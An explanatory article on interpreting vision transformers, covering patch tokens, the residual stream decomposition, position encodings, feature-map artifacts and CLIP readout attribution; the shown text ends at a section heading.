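# Interpreting vision transformers: patches, class tokens, artifact tokens and registers, and which language-model methods carry over

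## What is a vision transformer, and how does it differ from a language model?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes a sequence of words. Researchers designed the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, and it soon became the dominant architecture in natural language processing. Computer vision still relied on convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a nearly unmodified transformer could match or beat the best convolutional networks at classifying images if it was first trained on a very large dataset (14 million to 300 million images). Vision transformers now classify images, encode the images in systems that match pictures with captions, and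 process image inputs for many chatbots.

Interpretability research tries to work out what such networks compute internally, and its mechanistic branch aims to break that computation into parts a person can follow. An early mechanistic project studied a convolutional image classifier. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) then began similar work on text transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Researchers developed most of the current tools on language models and have since applied them back to images, because a vision transformer has almost the same architecture, though how far that reasoning holds depends on the architecture's details.

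### One image, step by step

Cutting an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $P$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. For example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with a patch size of 16 pixels gives 196 patches, in a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The model puts these numbers in a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix. The result is a patch token, the vector that represents the patch from then on.

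In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues described, a token also has 768 entries, but the match is a coincidence. They took the model's dimensions from BERT, an earlier text model, and no entry of the token corresponds to a particular pixel. ViT-Large uses 1,024 entries for the same patches.

The matrix treats all patches alike, so a token doesn't yet encode where its patch was in the image. The model therefore adds a learned vector to each token that is specific to its patch's position in the grid. It also puts a learned token that doesn't correspond to any patch at the front of the sequence. This class token, usually written [CLS], brings the total to 197 tokens.

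The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers in ViT-Base, 24 in ViT-Large and 32 in ViT-Huge. In each layer, attention first moves information between tokens, then a small two-layer network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. After the last layer, a classifier uses the final state of the class token to compute a score, or logit, for each possible label. Other vision transformers average the patch tokens instead, or pool them in some other way.

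Write $z_\ell$ for the states of all the tokens after layer $\ell$, one row per token. Each layer computes

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)),$$

where LN stands for layer normalisation. Both steps add something to the existing state and overwrite nothing. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers communicate through it. Unrolled over all layers, the final state of token $i$ is a plain sum,

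$$z_L^i = z_0^i + \sum_{\ell,h} a_{\ell,h}^i + \sum_{\ell} m_\ell^i,$$

in which $a_{\ell,h}^i$ is what attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$ added to the token and $m_\ell^i$ is what the MLP in that layer added. ViT-Base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so the sum has 157 terms: the initial token, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Nearly every method below exploits the fact that one can list these terms and look at them one at a time.

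An attention head is the part that moves information between tokens. Three learned matrices turn each token into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value (64 entries each in ViT-Base). The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the first token will draw on the second. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

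$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(z) = A\,V\,W_O,$$

where $D_h$ is the length of a query and $W_O$ maps the result back to the full width of the residual stream. The softmax makes each row of $A$ positive with a total of one, so every token receives a weighted average of the values. $A$ settles where the information comes from, and the value and output matrices settle what moves. Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote the heads of a layer as one joined-up operation, which is how efficient code runs them. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is mathematically the same as running each head alone and adding up the outputs, and it is their version that lets a researcher credit or blame a single head.

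Layer normalisation complicates the sum a little. Before each step, it subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each entry, divides by the standard deviation of the entries, and applies a learned scale and shift. Heads and MLPs therefore respond far more to the direction of a token's vector than to its norm, or length. The standard deviation varies across tokens and images, so the contributions add up exactly only when the researcher fixes it at each token's value for the image under study.

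Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) observe in *ViT-5* that the vision transformer's core design has barely changed since 2020, and that recent vision-language systems such as SigLIP-2 and Qwen3-VL still use essentially the original version to encode images. Over the same period, language models adopted new position encodings, simpler normalisation and gated MLPs. ViT-5 applies some of these refinements to images and adds four register tokens, which are learned tokens that don't correspond to any patch. It also multiplies the output of each step by a learned vector before adding it. This puts one more factor into the equations above, but the result is still a sum.

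### The tools

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to test whether they contain some piece of information, such as the colour of an object. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not whether the model uses it.

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state, skipping the remaining layers, to show what the model would predict from that state. Direct logit attribution, or direct attribution, uses the same output layer to split the final score for a label into contributions from individual heads and MLPs. This is possible because the final state is a sum that includes each component's output. The method measures only a component's direct effect on the output and misses any effect that passes through later layers.

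In activation patching, a researcher records a model's internal states on one input, inserts some of them into a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a March 2024 post by Joseph with Neel Nanda, gives a small example in which replacing what a single head in ViT's layer 11 computed for the class token switched the prediction from tabby cat to Border collie.

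Patching on a larger scale can identify circuits, which are small parts of the model's computation that suffice for a given behaviour. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a set of connections between heads and MLPs. It calls a circuit faithful if the model performs almost as well on the task when only those connections carry the relevant signal.

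Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so two further tools replace them with units meant to be easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few active items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The hope is that each feature has one meaning a person can name. A transcoder also uses a sparse dictionary, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from that MLP's input, so it replaces a step of computation rather than describing a state. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) shows why transcoders help with tracing circuits. Each feature writes a fixed direction into the residual stream, and each later feature reads along a fixed direction. The dot product of these two directions gives the earlier feature's direct influence on the later one, if the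 later one is active.

### Where the two kinds of model part ways

The comparison below sets the original vision transformer beside a language model of the GPT type, which predicts text one token at a time.

| | Vision transformer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Token vocabulary | None: any patch of pixels is a possible input | A fixed list, typically tens of thousands of word pieces or more |
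| Number of tokens | Set by image and patch size: 196 patches plus the class token in the example above | Set by the text, which a researcher can keep to a dozen or so |
| Position | A place in a two-dimensional grid, originally a learned vector added once at the input | A place in a one-dimensional order, now mostly encoded by rotating queries and keys |
| Attention mask | None: every token can draw on every other | Causal: a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens |
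| Place of the output | The class token, or a pool of the patch tokens | The last token, whose state yields the next word |
| Training signal | Labels, matching captions, or reconstruction of hidden patches, among others | Prediction of the next token |
| Natural tasks | Naming the main object; few others come ready-made | Any sentence with one clearly right continuation |

Not all of these differences come from using images instead of text. BERT, a text model, also has bidirectional attention and a class token, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues borrowed the class token from it. Some image models generate a picture piece by piece under a causal mask. The rows on masking and output therefore reflect the difference between BERT and GPT as much as the difference between images and text. The missing vocabulary and the shortage of tasks have more to do with vision itself and are harder to remove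 by changing the model's design.

### Does vision need methods of its own?

One view is that language-model methods should carry over with little new methodology. The main argument is that a vision transformer's equations include a residual stream, additive heads and a linear output, which are all that some methods need. The dot-product attribution in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* works for this reason. Joseph built Prisma, a software library for vision models, by adapting one for language models, and expected many existing techniques to transfer cleanly. A commenter on Joseph's post asked why a method that solved the problem for language should fail for images. The commenter thought the real obstacle was that mechanistic interpretability had yet to prove useful in any domain, and that extending it to vision would not change this.

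Supporters of this view can also explain why vision research lags. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) found that researchers understand models that combine images and text substantially less well than language models. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the slow progress in vision to a lack of accessible software and pre-trained weights. If this is right, much of the gap reflects work not yet done and will close as the tools become available.

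The opposing view is that images pose their own obstacles, starting with the number of tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) contrasts the short texts common in language-model studies with the hundreds of tokens in every image. A head in ViT-Base computes 197 × 197 = 38,809 attention weights for one image, whereas a head with a causal mask computes 120 for a 15-token sentence. A circuit that tracks every interaction between tokens soon becomes too large to read, and much of it is repetitive because many patches carry similar features. The paper therefore averages each feature over all tokens, which makes the circuit readable but removes information about where in the image the feature was active.

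This obstacle is real but easy to overstate, because language models can also handle long inputs, and a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches has only 50 tokens, including the class token. The difference is that researchers can control the length of text by writing a very short sentence that still poses the problem they want to study, whereas a picture of one zebra on a plain background takes up as many tokens as a picture of a crowded street.

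The lack of a vocabulary is a more fundamental difference, because it affects what a result means. The logit lens on a language model returns words. On a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, it returns one of 1,000 class names, whatever the patch contains. Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", and there is no list of words to determine which. Some features may have no short name. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports features in the middle layers that responded to the narrow space between two objects, or to vanishing points. Attaching a language model supplies a vocabulary but doesn't remove the difficulty. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) argues that existing studies of such combined systems often favour the features that line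 up with words, and that it remains less clear which visual properties the tokens encode.

Vision models also offer fewer tasks to study. Language researchers can study how a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary" and swapping one name changes it. An image classifier does little besides recognise a class, and its input has no single word to swap. Żukowska and colleagues call the transfer of circuit methods to vision non-trivial for these reasons. To remove a zebra from a photograph, they had to outline the animal, cut it out and use another model to fill in a plausible background. They also scored circuits by the target class's logit, because most vision classifiers have no fixed token dictionary over which to compare predictions. The rest of their procedure, including the patching, came from work on language models.

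That example suggests the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. The math inside the model carries over, and the difficulties lie in choosing what to feed the model and putting the result into words. Joseph, who answered "yes and no" when asked whether the two fields differ, suspects that language may be the special case, because people have already divided it into convenient concepts and researchers tend to look for the ones they have names for. Another commenter on the post made a similar point and concluded that image models are a good place to learn how to handle useful features nobody has named.

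## How do patch size, image resolution and position encoding shape the features found?

Methods built for language models treat each token as a meaningful unit, but a patch is a less meaningful unit than a word. Patch size, image resolution and position encoding all affect which features a researcher finds.

### Why a patch is not like a word

A language model's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, can also cut words in awkward places. But it cuts according to the text, so the same word usually gives the same pieces wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts at fixed pixel positions, whatever the picture shows. If the picture shifted by 8 pixels, each 16-pixel patch would cover a different part of the scene, and an eye that sat inside one patch might now straddle two or four.

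Patch contents also vary continuously. A language model looks up each token in a table, so a researcher can go through the table to see how a feature responds to every possible token. Each of the 768 numbers in a 16×16-pixel color patch can usually take 256 values, so exact repeats are rare outside blank areas. With no table of patches to go through, the researcher has to guess what a feature means from the patches that happen to activate it.

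The arbitrary borders between patches affect the features found. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* draws on 6,600 hand-labelled features from SAEs on every layer of three models. It describes a first-layer feature that fires on an L-shaped corner when the corner lines up with the patch grid, but not when the same corner falls across several patches. A convolutional network slides its filters over the image in small steps, so a corner detector there would respond in both cases. In the transformer, a corner that crosses a border is split into plain edges in separate tokens, which only attention can combine. The name "corner detector" is therefore too broad for this feature, which detects only corners that fit inside a patch.

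Researchers usually interpret a vision feature by looking at the whole images that activate it most. But an early feature of this kind may fire in only one patch of an image, so the whole image is little help in interpreting it. The study therefore also showed the patches that activated each feature most strongly, as language researchers do with tokens.

### What smaller patches and larger images cost

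The number of patches depends on patch size and image size together. The last column below includes the class token.

| Patch size | Image size | Patch tokens | Width of a patch as a share of the image | Attention weights per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 224 pixels | 196 | 7.1% | 38,809 |
| 8 pixels | 224 pixels | 784 | 3.6% | 616,225 |
| 16 pixels | 800 pixels | 2,500 | 2.0% | 6.3 million |
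| 8 pixels | 800 pixels | 10,000 | 1.0% | 100 million |

A method that scores tokens can't produce a map finer than the patch grid. For a 224 by 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches, the finest map has 14 by 14 cells. Published heat maps often look smoother because software has enlarged and blurred them, which adds no information. If a bird's eye and beak share a patch, the map can't show which of them mattered.

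Smaller patches and larger images both give a finer map. Smaller patches need a different input matrix, because an 8-pixel patch holds 192 numbers and a 16-pixel patch holds 768, and in practice they need a differently trained model. A larger image can go through the same model, but each patch then covers less of the scene. A corner that filled one patch at 224 pixels is more than three patches wide at 800, and most of those patches contain a straight edge or no edge. The same first-layer feature can therefore respond to different parts of an object at the two resolutions, even though the weights are the same.

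More patches can help the model. In *LookHere*, Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers at 224 pixels and tested them on larger images without further training. The larger size helped most on images with small objects, probably because those objects then covered more patches.

The compute needed for interpretability experiments rises quickly with the number of patches. An activation patching experiment that replaces one patch token at a time in each of 12 layers takes 2,352 runs with 196 patches and 30,000 runs with 2,500. Each run with 2,500 patches also processes about 13 times as many tokens, so the whole experiment takes at least 160 times as much compute. Tracing connections between SAE features also takes more compute, because the number of backward passes grows with the number of tokens multiplied by the number of features. *Interpreting vision transformers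 via residual replacement model* averages over tokens to keep circuits readable, and this also made the tracing about 200 times faster, which is roughly the number of tokens in each image.

Training an SAE requires a model's internal states for many images. One pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images gives about 250 million token states per layer with 16-pixel patches and a billion with 8-pixel patches. If each state has 768 two-byte entries, storing them would take about 390 gigabytes per layer with 16-pixel patches and 1.5 terabytes with 8-pixel patches. Researchers can avoid storing everything by computing states during training or by sampling tokens, but sampling may miss rare features that are active in only a few patches.

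### Learned positions

Attention by itself ignores order, so without a position signal the model would operate on what Fuller and colleagues call a "bag of patches". Even so, *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that vision transformers keep much of their performance when researchers degrade or remove the position signal, since the contents of the patches already suggest how they fit together.

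Write $x_i$ for the content of patch $i$ after the input matrix and $e_i$ for the learned position vector that the original vision transformer adds to it. The token that enters the first layer is then

$$z_0^i = x_i + e_i.$$

Position is therefore in the residual stream from the start. The $e_i$ are the same for every image, so a researcher can read them from the weights. The initial token in the sum for ViT-Base also splits into the patch embedding and the purely positional $e_i$, which gives 158 terms for a patch token instead of 157.

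The same split works inside the first attention layer. Leaving layer normalisation and the scaling factor aside, and writing $M = W_Q W_K^\top$ for the product of a head's query and key matrices, the score between patches $i$ and $j$ is

$$(x_i+e_i)M(x_j+e_j)^\top = x_iMx_j^\top + x_iMe_j^\top + e_iMx_j^\top + e_iMe_j^\top.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the image. If it is large whenever $j$ lies just above $i$, the head has a fixed tendency to attend to the patch directly above. This separation is harder in deeper layers, because attention and MLPs have already mixed content with position.

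*Active Spatial Guidance* (2026) notes that learned position vectors have the drawback of belonging to a fixed grid. A model trained at 224 pixels has 196 of them, and an 800-pixel image needs 2,500. The usual remedy is to interpolate, treating the 14 by 14 grid of vectors as a small picture and stretching it to 50 by 50. Most of the resulting vectors are blends that did not occur in training. One step in the new grid also equals only 0.28 of a step in the old one, so a head that learned to attend one patch up may now attend three or four patches up, or spread its attention over all of those patches.

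### Two-dimensional rotary encoding

Most language models now use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on position, rather than adding anything to the tokens. *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (Heo, Park and colleagues, 2024) studies how to extend RoPE from a sequence of words to a grid of patches.

The method groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as one complex number, so that multiplying by $e^{i\phi}$ rotates the pair by the angle $\phi$. For a patch in column $x$ and row $y$, the angle for pair $t$ is $\theta_t^x x + \theta_t^y y$, where the two $\theta$s set how fast the pair turns along each axis. When a query from patch $n$ meets a key from patch $m$, the two rotations partly cancel, and the score becomes

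$$s_{nm} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D_h}} \sum_t \mathrm{Re}\!\left[q_{n,t}\,\overline{k_{m,t}}\; e^{\,i\left(\theta_t^x (x_n - x_m) + \theta_t^y (y_n - y_m)\right)}\right].$$

The score depends on the patches' positions only through the differences $x_n - x_m$ and $y_n - y_m$, so moving both patches two columns to the right leaves it unchanged if their contents stay the same.

In the simpler, axial version, each pair rotates according to either the patch's column or its row. A ViT-Base head has 64 entries, which form 16 pairs for columns and 16 for rows. The fastest pair rotates by one radian per patch and the slowest by about a hundredth of that. Heo and colleagues argued that this version handles diagonal directions poorly because no pair depends on both coordinates. In their mixed version, each pair has a separate frequency for each axis, and every head in every layer learns its own frequencies.

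The main consequence for interpretability is that position initially enters the model only through the query-key products. The tokens that enter the first layer contain no position vector, and RoPE doesn't rotate the values that heads move between tokens. A linear probe could predict position from the input tokens only by using regularities in photographs, such as blue patches near the top.

In a rotary model, absolute position can still leak into the residual stream later, so the model may encode more than relative position. A head that attends one patch to the left has no patch to attend to when the query is in the first column, so its output differs at the border, and later layers can spread this difference inward. Convolutional networks learn position in a similar way from the zero padding at the edges of an image. The class token and registers can also provide absolute position. If the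 model doesn't rotate them, they behave as if they were at coordinates (0, 0), so a patch's offset from them is its absolute position.

### ViT-5 and DINOv3

When Wang and colleagues built ViT-5, they found that leaving the registers without rotary position encoding made the registers' attention scores with patches depend on where each patch was. The base-sized model reached 83.90% accuracy on ImageNet with these unrotated registers and 84.02% with no registers. Giving the registers their own rotary encoding, with a much higher frequency base than the patches used, raised accuracy to 84.16%. These differences are small, but their direction was the same at all three model sizes tested.

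ViT-5 also keeps learned absolute positions alongside RoPE, so position enters both the residual stream and the query-key products. RoPE alone lacks a direct signal for absolute position, which is a reasonable argument for keeping both. The ViT-5 paper's stated reason is that a model with RoPE alone would treat an image and a copy with its patches in mirrored order as equivalent. This is too strong, because the offsets in the formula above have a sign, and Heo and colleagues showed that the query and key matrices can supply a phase shift, which lets a head respond differently to left and right. Trained at 224 pixels, ViT-5 showed no noticeable loss of accuracy up to 512, whereas DeiT-III, a similar classifier with only learned positions, got worse quickly as images grew.

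DINOv2 and its successor, *DINOv3* (2025), both learn from images without labels. DINOv3 replaces DINOv2's learned positions with RoPE and increases the patch size from 14 to 16 pixels. The training images also grew from 224 to 256 pixels, so both models work on a grid of 16 by 16 patches.

DINOv3 sets patch coordinates by placing every image in a box that runs from −1 to 1 along each axis, rather than by counting patches. Neighbouring patches are therefore 0.125 apart at 256 pixels and 0.0625 apart at 512. Training randomly rescales the box by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which exposes the model to both spacings. The choice of coordinates matters when comparing heads across resolutions. If coordinates are patch counts, a head that attends one patch up can still do so at a higher resolution, but it then reaches across a smaller part of the scene. A head that uses box coordinates tends to reach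 across the same share of the image, so it skips more patches.

Neither choice makes the features independent of resolution. After further training on images of 512 and 768 pixels, DINOv3's feature maps looked stable even above 4,000 pixels. An earlier training stage used an older copy of the model as a guide to how similar an image's patches should be to one another. Giving that copy images at double resolution and then shrinking its feature maps back down raised the score on a segmentation benchmark from 53.6 to 55.7. The copy produced smoother and more useful features from the larger images with the same weights.

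### Position detectors and curve detectors

SAEs can pick out features that respond mainly to position. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found them with a score from earlier work on language models. Let $f_p$ be how often a feature is active at position $p$, $f$ how often it is active overall, and $T$ the number of patches. The score is the mutual information between the feature's activity and position:

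$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

A feature that fires equally often at every position scores zero, while one that always fires in the top row of a 14 by 14 grid and nowhere else scores 0.26 with natural logarithms. The study counted features above 0.05 as position detectors and reported that other reasonable thresholds gave similar results. In early layers, these features responded to particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers, they responded to more diffuse areas that together covered the whole image.

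The score measures where a feature fires but not why, so a sky detector could also score well, since photographs tend to have sky at the top. The score also favours broad areas, so a perfect detector for a single patch could score only 0.03 on this grid, below the threshold.

Tracing what activates a feature and what it affects gives better evidence that the model uses position. In the supervised model, which learned from labels, the study traced a feature for the left side of objects back to two narrow position detectors in the first layer. These fed a broader detector in the second layer, which contributed to the left-side feature in the fourth. Part of the input came from an error term, the part of the internal state that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the explanation is incomplete. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, had a similar circuit. A detector for the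 bottom of the image combined with an object detector to produce a feature for the background at the bottom.

Researchers had already found curve detectors in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier, so looking for them in a vision transformer tests whether the two kinds of network learn the same things. In the residual replacement study, researchers made artificial images with a curve in each patch, varied the angle and recorded each feature's strongest response. Each curve detector in one early layer responded most strongly to a specific angle, and together they covered the full range.

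The transformer's circuits also matched those in InceptionV1. In the transformer, colour-contrast features fed a line detector, which fed a curve detector, and lines and curves combined into a detector for the upper half of a round shape. InceptionV1 likewise builds lines from contrasts and curves from lines. The two architectures are very different, so the shared sequence suggests that it reflects something about images. But the artificial curves fitted inside patches, so the test couldn't show whether the detectors respond to a curve that crosses a patch border, which a sliding filter would handle easily.

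### Grid-like patterns in feature maps

A common way to visualise a vision model's features is to colour the patches so that those with similar final tokens get similar colours. In many models, these maps show a faint grid-like pattern unrelated to the image. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, traced this pattern to the position embeddings with three observations. When they replaced the patch contents with zeros, so that DINOv2 received only position vectors, the output showed much the same pattern. A DINOv2 model trained without position embeddings didn't show it. In a video, the pattern stayed in about the same place while the scene changed.

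The zero input is unlike anything the model saw in training, so its output alone would be weak evidence. The model trained without positions makes a much stronger case. Yang and colleagues then described the final features as a sum,

$$\mathrm{ViT}(x) \approx f(x) + g(E_{pos}) + h(x, E_{pos}),$$

in which $f$ depends on the image, $g$ on position, and $h$ on both. To estimate the parts, they ran 768 randomly cropped, resized and flipped views of the same image through the model. Whatever followed the objects went into $f$, and whatever stayed in place in the grid went into $g$.

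A coefficient based on mutual information measured how strongly the features depended on position, using the most position-dependent entry of the token. It fell from 0.44 before the separation to 0.22 for the image part in DINOv2, from 0.34 to 0.06 in DeiT-III, and from 0.11 to 0.08 in CLIP. Some dependence should remain, because objects aren't spread evenly over photographs. A small network trained to predict the image part also raised DINOv2's segmentation score on one benchmark from 83.60 to 84.84.

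These patterns are distinct from high-norm artifact tokens. Yang and colleagues found them in small and base-sized models that had no extreme norms, and found weaker ones in a DINOv2 model with registers. *DINOv3* describes a different irregularity, in which long training made unrelated patches look alike while their norms stayed stable. Researchers can't tell which of these they are seeing from a messy feature map alone.

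Position embeddings probably don't fully account for the irregular tokens. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, concluded that they can't, and questioned the assumption of a fixed pattern. In their tests, subtracting such a pattern lowered one CLIP-based method's average segmentation score from 32.21 to 30.96. They got cleaner maps by shifting and flipping the image, moving the resulting features back into place and averaging them, which needs no model of the pattern.

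Changing the type of encoding doesn't reliably remove the problem either. Yang and colleagues saw patterns in models with fixed, learned and rotary positions. Their rotary example, EVA-02, is a poor test because it was trained to imitate CLIP and may have copied CLIP's patterns. *What DINO saw* (2026) found position biases across several training objectives and encodings, often as ramps, in which some entries of the output rise or fall steadily across the image. Finetuning an existing DINOv2 model with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores more as distance increases, gave more uniform features, even though the embeddings used as training targets were biased. The researchers didn't train a model with ALiBi from scratch, so it remains open whether that would work as well.

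Researchers can subtract much of this position information because a linear probe can find it. *Franca* (2025) learns one direction for rows and one for columns, removes each token's component in that plane, and repeats the process, typically up to nine times. This leaves any position information that a linear method can't detect. It may also discard useful information, since a model needs to know where an object is to draw a box around it. When Yang and colleagues trained an object detector on their cleaned features, the first results were disappointing, and adding fixed position vectors back improved them.

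### Comparing features across resolutions

Before comparing a feature at two resolutions, a researcher should check whether the software assigned positions to the new grid by interpolating, counting patches or rescaling a box. It also helps to check whether the attention heads behave the same way at both resolutions. Fuller and colleagues averaged attention maps over 5,000 images for a patch in the centre. At 224 pixels, one head in each of two models attended mainly to the area above that patch. On larger images, both heads attended to other areas. One of these models used distance penalties, which need no interpolation, so a head's behaviour can change with resolution even when no position vectors are interpolated.

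The model's predictions may also change with image size. In the same experiments, the classifiers predicted "bakery" and "church" too rarely on larger images and "mobile home" and "sports car" too often. A feature that behaves differently on larger images may therefore reflect a real change in what the model computes.

Image resolution also affects the tools used to study features. An SAE trained on 224-pixel images may reconstruct tokens from larger ones poorly, so researchers should measure its error again before interpreting its features. A feature's highest activation in an image tends to rise with the number of patches because there are more chances for a high value. The position score above tends to fall as patches are added. For the perfect top-row detector, it drops from 0.26 to 0.10 on a 50 by 50 grid, although the detector's behavior hasn't changed.

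Shifting the image can separate the effects of patch borders from those of position. A shift by a whole patch moves most patches without changing their contents, so if a feature's response changes, the likely cause is position or the new surroundings at the edge. A shift by half a patch also changes what each patch contains. If the feature persists after the first shift but disappears after the second, as we would expect of the corner feature, the patch borders are the likely reason.

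## Where does the model put its answer, and can intermediate states be read?

A language model always predicts the next word from the last token, but vision transformers differ in what they compute their output from. Some use the class token, some average the patch tokens, and some apply one more attention step over the patches. This choice affects how cleanly the output splits into contributions and whether training shapes the final patch states at all.

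### Three readouts

Number the class token 0 and the patches 1 to $N$, and write $E$ for the classifier's weight matrix, which has one row per class. In a class-token model, the logits are

$$y = \mathrm{LN}(z_L^0)\,E^\top.$$

Layer normalisation's division by the standard deviation $\sigma$ is the only step that doesn't split into one part per term. With $\sigma$ fixed at its value for the image, as before, the logits are exactly the sum of one contribution from each of ViT-Base's 157 terms, plus a constant that is the same for every image.

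A model with an averaged readout, also called global average pooling, typically computes

$$y = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_L^i\right)E^\top.$$

With $\sigma$ fixed, this also splits exactly, both by component and by final patch. There are many more terms, 196 × 157 = 30,772 in ViT-Base, because everything that heads and MLPs write to any patch now reaches the output directly. To find how much a head drew from patch $j$, the researcher adds up column $j$ of its attention matrix, which gives the total attention patch $j$ receives from all patches, and multiplies that total by the value of patch $j$.

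However, a final patch state may also contain information from elsewhere in the image. *SAP-ViT* (2026) warns of this for the medical image classifier it describes, which adds up predictions from final patch states. The system therefore includes a separate module that estimates which input patches that information came from.

SigLIP, an image-text model from Google, has no class token and uses attention pooling. After the last layer, a learned query, the same for every image, attends to the final patch states:

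$$v = \sum_{h}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i^h\,\mathrm{LN}(z_L^i)\,W^h, \qquad y = v + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(v)).$$

Here $\alpha_i^h$ is the weight that head $h$ of the pooling step gives to patch $i$, and $W^h$ is the product of that head's value and output matrices. Once the weights are fixed, $v$ splits exactly by head and patch, but the MLP's output doesn't because the MLP is non-linear. The weights also come from a softmax over all patches, so an earlier component that changes one patch's key changes every patch's weight, and the component's share of the sum doesn't include this effect.

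An older version of CLIP, built on a convolutional network, ends in attention pooling with no MLP after it. This lets *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) express the whole image vector as a sum over heads, image positions and the individual neurons that feed the pooling layer.

Deriving such a sum by hand for each new architecture is tedious. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) automates it with a function that works backwards through the model's computation, splitting every linear step and stopping at non-linear ones. The function also handles averaged readouts and models that merge patches or limit attention to small windows.

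### Splitting CLIP's image vector

In the standard CLIP vision transformer, a matrix $P$ projects the final class token into a space that images share with captions. The model compares an image with a caption by measuring the angle between their vectors. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits the image vector by layer, head and patch.

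Leaving the final layer normalisation aside for a moment, the residual stream gives

$$z_L^0P = z_0^0P + \sum_{\ell,h} a_{\ell,h}^0P + \sum_\ell m_\ell^0P.$$

Each head's output for the class token is itself a weighted sum over the tokens it attended to:

$$a_{\ell,h}^0 = \sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_{\ell,h}^i\,\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1}^i)\,W_{\ell,h}.$$

Multiplying one term of this sum by $P$ gives $c_{i,\ell,h}$, the direct contribution of token $i$ through head $h$ of layer $\ell$. ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches has 28,368 of these vectors (12 layers × 12 heads × 197 tokens). Adding them over tokens gives each head's contribution, and adding them over heads and layers gives each token's contribution. Every $c_{i,\ell,h}$ lies in the space shared with captions, so its dot product with a caption's vector measures how much that term adds to the image's similarity to the caption.

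The final normalisation turns a state $x$ into $\gamma(x-\mu)/\sigma+\beta$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Gandelsman and colleagues recorded $\mu$ and $\sigma$ while the model processed the image, folded $\gamma/\sigma$ into $P$, and divided the remaining constant equally among the attention terms. One can instead subtract each term's own mean from it, which is exact because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Both methods give the same total but can assign different contributions to individual terms, so their heat maps may differ slightly.

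As a toy example, take a residual stream with four entries, two patches and one head in the last layer. The head gives a weight of 0.5 to a cat patch, 0.25 to a sofa patch, and 0.25 to the class token, whose value is zero here. After the output matrix, the cat patch's value is (8, 2, −4, −6) and the sofa patch's is (0, −4, 0, 4). All other contributions to the class token sum to (1, −1, 1, −1). Its final state is then (5, −1, −1, −3), with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Suppose the score for "cat" is the first entry minus the last, after both are divided by the standard deviation.

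| Source | Written to the class token | Contribution to the "cat" score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat patch | (4, 1, −2, −3) | 2.33 |
| Sofa patch | (0, −1, 0, 1) | −0.33 |
| Everything else | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.67 |
| Total | (5, −1, −1, −3) | 2.67 |

The contributions add up exactly, but they don't predict the effect of removing one. Without the sofa patch's term, the state would be (5, 0, −1, −4). Its standard deviation would rise to 3.24, so the score would be 2.78, an increase of 0.11 instead of the 0.33 predicted from the patch's contribution.

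The example also shows why an attention map is a poor substitute for this calculation. The map contains only the attention weights, but a token's contribution also depends on its value vector. The map also omits the skip connection, which carries the class token's earlier state around the head.

### What the decomposition found

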